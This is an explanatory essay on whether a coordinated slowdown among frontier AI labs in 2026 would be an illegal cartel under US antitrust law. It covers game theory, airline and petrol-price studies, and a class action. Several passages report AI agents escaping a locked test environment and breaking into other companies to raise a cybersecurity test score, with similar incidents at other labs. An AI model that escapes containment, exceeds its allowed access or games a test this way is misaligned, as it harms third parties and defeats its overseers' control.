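# Coordinated slowdown among frontier AI labs as a cartel problem: public calls as signals, and what governments can authorise

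## The calls for a slowdown and the competition law they meet

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. The best-known examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's lab, formerly xAI). Between June and September 2026, leaders of all four publicly called for slower development. Under the most detailed proposals, the labs would slow down together.

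The four labs compete for the same customers. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, is meant to stop such companies from agreeing to compete less, on the theory that competition gives buyers better and cheaper products. Lawyers call an agreement between competitors a horizontal agreement. If the competitors agree to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would, the agreement is an output restriction, which courts treat about as harshly as price-fixing. An agreed slowdown therefore has the form of a cartel, whatever its motives. It also conflicts with the purpose of competition law, which protects the same competitive pressure that the labs describe as dangerous.

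Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement in model capabilities without stopping it. It differs from a pause, which temporarily stops a defined kind of training or release.

### June to September 2026

Anthropic made the first explicit offer to slow down on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, its internal research group. By then, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark saw this as movement towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They thought the world should have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development so that alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend) could keep up. They wrote that if labs could check on each other, Anthropic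 expected to slow down or pause as long as the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Favaro and Clark admitted that no such means existed. Verification lets each lab or a third party check whether the others are keeping to a limit. It is harder for AI than for missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a silo and a lab that carried on in secret could take the lead. A credible pause would also need terms that set what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. An engineer can read these requirements as design problems, but the call for a pause also raises a competition law problem. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that a market leader had just announced that it was ready to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors would verifiably do the same.

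An accident at OpenAI in July was followed by a petition. On 21 July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

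A week later, on 28 July, employees of several labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day after publication, when the blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories listed in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, while SpaceXAI was notably absent.

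The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the statement, wrote that coordinating a slowdown "comes with a host of eg antitrust issues".

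*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) sets out the events of Saturday 12 September hour by hour. At 10 a.m. Eastern time Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay of about 3,800 words. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of the earlier calls, quoted it on X with the comment "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details still needed working through. Four rivals had spoken within nine hours, but it is less clear what they had agreed on. None of the three replies, as Berkowitz quotes them, contains a rate, a threshold or a date, and Berkowitz left open whether the four meant the same thing by "slow".

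### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that training continue, but that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard each model and outside evaluators confirm that they had done so.

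Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He offered this as reassurance, but a cartel also works by sparing its members the commercial cost of holding back, and a plaintiff's lawyer could easily draw the parallel.

Of the plan's three steps, Anthropic could take only one by itself, which was to embed evaluators. Under this step, each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the evaluation organisation METR, ongoing employee-level access. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable and committed Anthropic to it at once. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*,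 added that the evaluators may publish without Anthropic's editorial control, apart from redactions on grounds such as security and third-party confidentiality. Altman called embedding evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought the comparison failed because the government requires bank supervisors and they can impose heavy fines, whereas a lab chooses its own evaluators and may end up paying them. Karpf has a point about enforcement. Invited evaluators can still observe and report more than outsiders could before, but Anthropic can presumably withdraw the invitation.

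Amodei called the second step "democratic coordination". Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He conceded that some of this was legally challenging and would need government support, and in a footnote he included an antitrust waiver in that support. According to Parekh's summary, he wanted regulation that covers every US frontier lab, so that no company suffers for slowing down, alongside voluntary industry standards. He favoured checkpoints tied to what a model can do over limits on inputs such as computing power, which he thought were easier to game. For example, a model able to break out of common test environments would need certified alignment properties before release.

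The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Amodei ranked the possible deals by difficulty. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons seemed feasible to him, and testing before release through a global standards body seemed harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement seemed barely possible, and he did not expect a full pause any time soon. China also limits how far the earlier steps can go, because Amodei would not have the democracies slow down by more than American companies' lead over China.

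On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation.

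### Why no lab wants to slow down alone

A lab that slows down by itself releases its next model later than its rivals do, and its customers and investors can go elsewhere. The danger it was worried about hardly shrinks, because the other labs are still building. Anthropic argues in its essay that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is and not much more, and that everyone could end up less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up.

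Felstead observed that each lab may think itself more careful than the others and so conclude that the world is better off if it stays ahead. This makes a slowdown even harder to achieve. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published a letter calling on all labs to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

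Some sceptics reject this account. "It is their company. They could just stop," the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the July statement. On 12 September David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said a refusal would expose their calls for a slowdown as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the companies they bind. The sceptics are right that nothing physically prevents a lab from stopping, and OpenAI did stop training for a time in July. But a short halt after an accident sets a lab back far less than months of deliberately slower progress, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were looking to float on the stock market, although OpenAI had postponed its flotation beyond the end of the year.

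If the account is right, a slowdown will last only if each lab holds back on the condition that the others do too. That dependence also turns a business decision into a question for competition law.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The central American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section outlaws "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would catch almost any contract, since every contract ties somebody's hands, and the Supreme Court has held since 1911 that it reaches only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff thus has two main things to prove: that there was an agreement, and that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably. (The restraint must also touch interstate or foreign commerce, which nobody would dispute for products that the labs sell worldwide.)

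An agreement takes at least two independent parties, and a shared understanding is enough, even without a document or signature. A parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one party, as the Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), so Google cannot conspire with Google DeepMind, though Google DeepMind can conspire with a separate company such as Anthropic. A company that decides for itself to develop less, release later or stop altogether falls outside Section 1, even if the decision hurts its customers. Section 2 of the Act does cover companies acting alone, but it concerns firms that gain or keep a monopoly by shutting rivals out, and a lab that holds itself back generally leaves its rivals more room to compete.

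Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, a great deal turns on which of two tests the court applies.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement without examining its effects or the reasons for it. Judges reserve this treatment for kinds of agreement that long experience has shown almost always harm competition, making a full inquiry unnecessary. Price-fixing is the standard example. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in a passage that Felstead quotes, the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn both price-fixing and output limitation because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". If three labs agreed to release no new model before March and the per se rule applied, they could not defend themselves by showing that prices stayed low, that their motives were good or that the models were dangerous.

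Under the rule of reason, which governs most agreements between competitors, the court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm, usually by defining a market and proving that the defendants have power in it. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants put forward a benefit, such as a better product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can then answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. The process takes years and extensive expert testimony, and most plaintiffs fail at the first step. The choice of test could therefore decide the case for the three labs and their March date. Even the rule of reason may help them less than they hope, because only benefits to competition count, and Felstead doubts that a court would accept safety as one.

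### Who can sue, and for what

The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department can bring civil suits to stop an agreement, and only it can bring criminal charges. A violation of Section 1 is a felony. The Act's maximum fine is $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, but a court can go higher, to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost. Individuals also face up to ten years in prison. In practice the department reserves criminal charges for flagrant per se violations, such as price-fixing and bid-rigging. It would be unusual to prosecute a slowdown that executives debated in public, for stated reasons of safety, but those executives might still worry about going to prison.

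The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition", a phrase that covers whatever Section 1 covers and somewhat more. The Commission can order a company to stop the conduct, but it cannot bring criminal charges or collect triple damages.

State attorneys general can sue under federal law for an injunction, and for triple damages on behalf of their residents. Most can also sue under their own state's antitrust statutes. They answer to their own voters, and a federal decision not to act against the labs does not bind them.

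Private plaintiffs are the least predictable group. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss, plus legal fees, and can ask for an injunction. Customers with small losses can combine in a class action. The plaintiffs who sued in September want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount and has no right to make the others contribute. If a jury found that a slowdown had cost subscribers $1 billion, the judgment would be $3 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant. Proving the loss would be hard, though, because nobody knows what customers would have paid for a model that no lab built.

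A lab's lawyers may advise against an agreement even if they do not expect to lose in court, because it could lead to years of litigation with several kinds of plaintiff who do not coordinate with each other. Felstead argues that this prospect already discourages safety collaborations that a court might well have upheld.

### Four things that the debate merges

People who argue about "the slowdown" often mean different things by it, and the law treats them very differently.

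Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab may slow down on its own. OpenAI's training halt in July and Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else were both unilateral. A lab faces more legal risk if it announces its decision in terms that invite rivals to follow, but the slowdown itself is lawful.

Labs may ask for regulation together. Petitioning immunity, or the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, protects companies from antitrust liability for asking the government to act, even when the law they want would hurt their competitors. The employees' request of 28 July is a request of this kind. The immunity does not cover a private arrangement that the companies make while they wait for an answer.

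An agreement among labs to slow down falls under Section 1, even if they call it a standard, a commitment or a framework. In part of Amodei's plan, companies jointly limit the rate of progress. Without legal cover, that would be such an agreement, which is presumably why he wrote that it would need government support.

A government may also order every lab to slow down. Companies that obey a binding legal command are not conspiring with each other, and Felstead considers a statute of this kind the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Governments can already act quickly. In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, by Parekh's count, without needing any rival's consent. But the order must be legally binding. If an official only encourages the labs to slow down, they have no legal duty to do so, and can still only act alone or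 by agreement.

The same statement can fit more than one of these descriptions. When Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, he may have meant that it would improve its own safety practices, which requires no exemption, or that it would act together with its rivals, which might require one. Lehane's confirmation that OpenAI was already working with two rivals makes the second reading more plausible, but it matters a great deal whether that work concerned tests for dangerous behaviour or a timetable.

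## How a public statement can lead rivals to slow down together

None of the statements of September 2026 obliged a lab to slow down, but they could still lead the labs to slow down together. Each lab's best move depends on what it expects the others to do, and a public statement can change those expectations. Economists call it signalling when companies convey their intentions to rivals so that they can align their conduct. Companies can use signalling to align on a higher price as well as on a safety measure.

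### From a statement to a shared course

A lab may be willing to slow down if it can count on its rivals to do the same, but not know what they want. A public statement gives it some information. Until Anthropic said in June that it expected to hold back if one condition was met, such a lab could only guess whether Anthropic would ever do so.

A public statement also creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it and knows that the others have too. If Anthropic had instead written privately to OpenAI, Google DeepMind would still have had to guess Anthropic's intentions, and OpenAI could not have counted on Google DeepMind to slow down.

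Labs that all want to slow down might still do it in different ways, such as longer testing, smaller training runs or later releases. A statement that names one course gives them all the same thing to copy, which economists call a focal point. "Pace the frontier" is a weak focal point because it specifies no rate. Embedded evaluators are a better one because a rival can tell exactly what it would have to provide: offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

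The last ingredient is a condition, such as "we will if they do", which limits what a lab can lose by slowing down. A lab that promises to slow down unconditionally gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, quote an example from an Alaska Airlines call with investors in 2008. The company said that, given fuel prices, all carriers needed to cut capacity in proportion. Alaska would start with some cuts and see what its competitors did, and if it lost ground it would be "very capable of reversing those actions".

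Alaska acted first and kept the option of reversing its move. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down once the other labs verifiably had. If every lab makes that offer, they can all be sincere and still keep racing, because each is waiting for the others to slow down first.

### A worked example with two labs

Suppose in every period, say a quarter, labs A and B each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers below are what each outcome is worth to them, with A's payoff first.

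| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the labs face this choice only once, both race. When B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. When B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talking does not solve it, because a lab that had promised to pace would still gain by racing, and its rival knows that.

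In reality the labs face this choice repeatedly, so racing today may leave a lab worse off later. Suppose each lab paces until it detects the other racing, then races for ever. Whether this keeps them pacing depends on the discount factor, d, the weight a lab gives to the next period's payoff compared with this period's. If d is 0.8, a payoff of 10 next quarter is worth 8 today, and the same payoff in two quarters is worth 6.4.

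Pacing for ever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A lab that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Pacing is at least as good as cheating if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, or d ≥ 0.5. So the labs keep pacing if each values the next period at least half as much as this one.

That calculation assumes that a lab notices cheating after one period, but a training run is easy to hide. If a cheating lab collects 5 for k periods before the other lab finds out, cheating is worth (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d), and pacing is at least as good only if dᵏ ≥ 0.5. When k is 4, d must be at least about 0.84. A lab whose d is 0.8 therefore does better by cheating if it can hide it for four quarters, but not for three. Pacing forever is worth 15 to that lab, while cheating is worth 14.8 if hidden for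 three quarters and 16.8 if hidden for four.

For this reason, verification matters more than statements. Statements do not change the payoffs in the table, but an evaluator who can see training runs makes k smaller. Statements are still useful because racing for ever is also stable. If A expects B to race whatever happens, A can do no better than race too. Statements may help the labs move from racing to pacing, but without verification the labs may not keep pacing.

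The discount factor also falls if a lab thinks the game may end soon. Suppose a lab is perfectly patient but sees a 30% chance in each period that somebody's self-improving AI will settle the race for good. Its d is then 0.7. Since 0.7² is 0.49, two periods of hidden cheating are too many.

### When a disaster would hit both labs

In the table, a lab that races alone comes out ahead. Anyone who believes Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet has reason to doubt this, since such a disaster would also hurt the lab that caused it. Let D be the loss each lab expects from a disaster if at least one of them races. Subtracting D changes every payoff except those where both pace. If D is 3, two pacing labs still get 3 each, a lone racer gets 2 while the other lab gets −3, and two racing labs get −2 each.

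Now A prefers to pace if B paces (3 against 2) and to race if B races (−2 against −3). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B pacing. A should pace if p is at least 1/(D − 1), which is 0.5 when D is 3 and 0.25 when D is 5. If D is below 2, no value of p is high enough, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

A statement can achieve much more in this game. If it raises A's estimate of p from 0.4 to 0.6, A switches from racing to pacing even without a threat of punishment. But A should still be wary, because a lab that secretly plans to race has a reason to make the same statement. It gets 2 instead of −2 if its rival paces.

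For a public statement to work, the labs must also share the fear of a disaster. A lab that thinks the danger is small will race whatever the others say, and labs that fear a disaster may then race too because they expect that lab to race. ABC News reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

The example also assumes that one racing lab is as dangerous as two. If a second racer added more than 1 to the expected loss, each lab would do better to slow down even if the other kept racing. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause changes little except who is in front implies that the second racer adds less than that. This is a factual claim about the danger, and it is weaker for a lab well ahead of the rest.

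### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

There are too few frontier AI labs, over too short a time, to test whether public statements align rivals' behaviour. Aryal and colleagues studied this question in US airlines, after passengers sued several of them for allegedly using public statements to coordinate on offering fewer seats. They collected 520 transcripts of quarterly earnings calls, in which executives talk to investors and analysts, from 11 airlines between late 2002 and the end of 2016. About 41% of the calls by legacy carriers (mostly long-established airlines such as American, Delta and United) mentioned "capacity discipline" or the same idea in other words.

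They compared this talk with the number of seats each airline offered on each route each month. Their model accounted for the airline's usual capacity on the route, its overall plans for the quarter and trends at both airports. When all the legacy carriers on a route had talked about discipline, airlines offered 2.02% fewer seats there on average in the months that followed. In a stricter version of the model, the cut was 1.5%. Fares seem to have risen by about 0.6%.

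When only one airline on a route talked, it went on to offer 1.7% more seats. When every legacy carrier but one talked, capacity did not fall, and the silent airline did not cut its own seats either. Airlines also did not cut seats on routes they had to themselves. If executives had only been telling investors about cuts they had already decided on, seats should have fallen in all three cases.

Economists call such statements cheap talk, because they bind nobody and nobody can check them. Theorists had already shown that cheap talk can sustain collusion where rivals observe each other's conduct only imperfectly, as airlines do. Rivals can compare what they hear from each other with what they see in the market.

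Aryal and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as proof of collusion, since the airlines chose when to talk. The effect also depends on how routes are defined, and it disappears if all the airports in a city count as one. This seems to be due to New York and Washington, which have three airports each, because the effect returns when those two cities are excluded.

The study makes it plausible that public talk goes with restraint when every major rival joins in. If so, Zuckerberg's refusal matters more than another endorsement would. The size of the effect is a poor guide to AI, because a lab that loses its lead may never recover it, whereas an airline can restore a flight within weeks. Airlines also expected to profit from having fewer seats to fill. Their 2% cut was also very small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for alignment.

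### Petrol stations in Perth

Rivals can coordinate even without making statements. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) analysed 1.6 million daily petrol prices from 687 stations in Perth, Australia, between 2001 and 2015. The state required every station to file its next day's price by 2 p.m. and charge it for 24 hours. A government website, Fuelwatch, published all the prices to help drivers, but this also let each company see every price change its rivals made.

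Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles, with a sharp jump followed by days of undercutting. BP, which had about 22% of the stations, set out to lead the jumps. From April 2009 it raised its prices on Wednesdays and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August Caltex moved its jump to Friday and the others followed, which left BP 10–15% more expensive than its rivals for two days a week. BP put up with this for four months, and then a price war broke out.

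In March 2010 BP skipped its Wednesday price jump for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised theirs on Thursday. BP returned to leading on Wednesdays with some of its stations, but in six later weeks it held back to test whether the others would raise prices without it. Woolworths and Coles didn't do so in the first test but did in the next ones. By August 2012 the companies no longer needed a leader, and they had also settled on cutting prices by exactly two cents a litre per day between jumps.

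The average margin rose from 4.85 to 10.01 cents a litre after March 2010. Margins were also rising across Australia, and between 19% and 64% of the increase was specific to Perth, depending on the years compared. Byrne and de Roos could not rule out that the companies had also spoken to each other.

Byrne later studied retailers in Melbourne who shared price data through a private platform. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, he says they got similar results without any calls to Australian petrol cartels of the 1990s, which needed 40 to 45 phone calls to arrange an increase. Less information can also weaken competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found this happened after a legal settlement cut one company off from its rivals' detailed prices. The company could not respond to moves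 it could not see, which made its own prices more of a commitment.

Two lessons from Perth seem to carry over to AI. BP persuaded its rivals by going first at a visible cost. And although the companies could monitor each other perfectly, they chose very simple rules, presumably because simple rules are easy to copy and check. A rule such as "no release before outside evaluators have reported" should therefore be easier to coordinate on than a formula for the rate of progress. But coordination would still be hard for the labs. BP needed more than three years, even with perfect monitoring and a product with a single price. The labs have no equivalent of Fuelwatch, and Amodei thought they might have only six to twelve months.

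### Which words cost something

BP's rivals could infer from its losses that it meant to lead, because a company without that intention would hardly have accepted them. Rival labs can test each other's statements and actions the same way, by asking whether a lab that intended to keep racing would have said or done the same thing.

Most of the September statements fail this test. Musk gave up nothing by writing that Amodei was right. Anthropic also gave up nothing by making its June offer, since it would have no obligation until the others had verifiably slowed down, and nobody could yet verify that. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

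Rivals could also look at Anthropic's record. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled this back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A lab that expects the lone pacer's payoff of 0 has a good reason to withdraw such a promise, but rivals will trust its next one less. Five months after the June offer, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wanted to slow it.

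Admitting embedded evaluators is stronger evidence of a lab's intentions than a public statement, because evaluators may publish things the lab would prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic had begun working with them by November. The strength of this evidence depends on the evaluators' independence. Karpf thought that if evaluators were paid Anthropic-level salaries, the money would come from funders deeply invested in Anthropic, and that if they were paid much less, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Evaluators also do little to slow a lab's progress, so a lab that meant to race could still admit them if it expected to pass inspection.

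Altman gave up something larger when he ruled out a stock market flotation in 2026. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Delaying a flotation costs money, but companies do so for many reasons. Anthropic did not follow, and Karpf remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's flotation.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. He also argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to raise safety standards pushes other labs to race too. If he is right, Anthropic's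 public calls for a slowdown conflict with the signal its models send to rivals, and the models cost more to produce.

### David Sacks's challenge

On 12 September, Sacks dared the labs to slow down without waiting for government. He went further two days later in a Bloomberg interview, which 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) summarises. He said that making its products safe was a company's basic duty, and that companies should not ask for an antitrust exemption or liability protection in exchange, which felt to him like haggling. He described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reported that he wanted ordinary product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline the labs. He also did not share the fear behind the calls, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up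 to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

His dare is a poor test of sincerity. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will still refuse to slow down alone, and so will a lab that only wants favourable rules. A lab would show that it was insincere if it kept racing after its rivals had verifiably slowed down.

Sacks is more convincing about the exemption, since a lab does not need one to slow down alone. His challenge is also harder for a front-runner to dismiss, because a lab with a lead can give up part of it and still be ahead. Amodei reasons the same way about countries, and would let the democracies slow down by as much as their lead over China.

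Altman, at least, accepted part of the challenge. On 14 September, he said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation, and that it now writes "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to raise capability significantly, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Altman wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", since safety cases and monitoring have significant costs, but he did not say how much slower.

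### What the labs did, and why

The biggest sacrifice after 12 September came at the end of the month, when OpenAI scrapped a planned model release over safety concerns. According to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026), the announcement came in the same week that President Trump and leading AI executives signed an accord at the White House. The accord encouraged measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

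Releases continued, though. On 23 November OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's paying users (MacRumors, 2026), four months after GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the July break-in. Companies can number their models however they like, but this jump does not suggest a sharp slowdown. Amodei himself wrote in November that "everything is happening faster". The September calls may still have slowed progress, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

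It is also hard to tell whether a lab that held back was responding to its rivals or to its own problems. OpenAI's restraint clearly began with its own problems. After the July break-in it paused parts of its training for two weeks. In mid-August it was still holding back its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.)

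In early August OpenAI had also delayed Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, because of the model's hacking abilities. On 1 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the company would restrict who could use those abilities.

OpenAI was not copying Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was insisting in August that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Even Altman's decision on the flotation came before Amodei's essay. He announced it in an interview on Friday 11 September, although the interview wasn't published until Saturday.

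Labs could also slow down at the same time because they had all run into the same problem, much as airlines might all cut flights when fuel becomes expensive. Anthropic found that Claude had done something similar to what OpenAI's agents did, and Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, as MacRumors noted. But Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown, so an accident at a lab does not necessarily persuade it to support one. Amodei made it harder to tell whether a lab was responding to a shared problem or to a rival's public call when he urged every frontier company to "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them", referring to the OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in.

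OpenAI's promise to embed evaluators, which came days after Anthropic's, was the clearest response to a rival's words. The promise alone does not restrict any lab's output, but in the two-lab game it would shorten the time a lab could cheat undetected. It is less clear whether the safety cases were also a response. Altman described them after Amodei's essay appeared, but Lehane had written several days before the essay that OpenAI would support international rules on when development should slow or stop.

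The evidence of alignment between labs would be stronger if a lab learned that its rivals were holding back models and then held back one of its own that had passed its safety tests. OpenAI said that safety concerns about its own systems caused its delays in August and led it to scrap a release in September.

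## Judging whether public statements amount to an agreement

Competitors may lawfully watch, influence and copy each other, as long as they don't agree to do so. The petrol companies in Perth followed BP's price jumps for years, but without proof of contact, an American court would probably have found no violation of Section 1. Even if an economist showed that Amodei's essay changed what OpenAI did, a judge would still have to decide whether the two companies had committed themselves to something.

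### The class action

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic*, No. 3:26-cv-10693). The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

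*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs date the agreement mainly to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay. They trace its beginnings to the employees' July statement, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They claim that subscribers will get less for their money because the models will improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

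The plaintiffs do not object to a lab deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to labs asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of a private agreement, which would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, apparently shares Amodei's fear of an AI disaster. He said AI "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

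Stan reported that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including one by Amodei and one by Altman. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one. A jury could take the two statements together to mean that one chief executive thought the talks needed permission and the other intended to go ahead without it, though Altman may have meant only OpenAI's own safety work.

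News outlets appear to have reported no developments in the case since the complaint. Defendants usually file a motion to dismiss next, which asks the judge to end the case before either side has to hand over evidence.

### Agreement or parallel conduct

In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court described an agreement as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". A plaintiff can prove one with direct evidence, such as a signed document or a recording of a meeting, or with circumstantial evidence from which a court can infer it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treats evidence as direct only if it proves the agreement without inference.

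Altman wrote "I agree" in his post of 12 September, but he was agreeing with the opinion that "we need to pace the frontier". A judge would have to infer that he was also committing OpenAI to act on it, and that the others were committing their companies. The plaintiffs will therefore probably need circumstantial evidence.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) sets the standard for a complaint that infers an agreement from parallel conduct. Telephone customers had sued the big regional phone companies, which stayed out of each other's territories although Congress had opened local markets to competition. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. It reasoned that parallel conduct is consistent with an agreement, but just as consistent with companies separately making the same choice. Each former monopolist might prefer to stay in its own territory and expect its neighbours to do the same.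 A complaint must therefore contain facts that make an agreement plausible.

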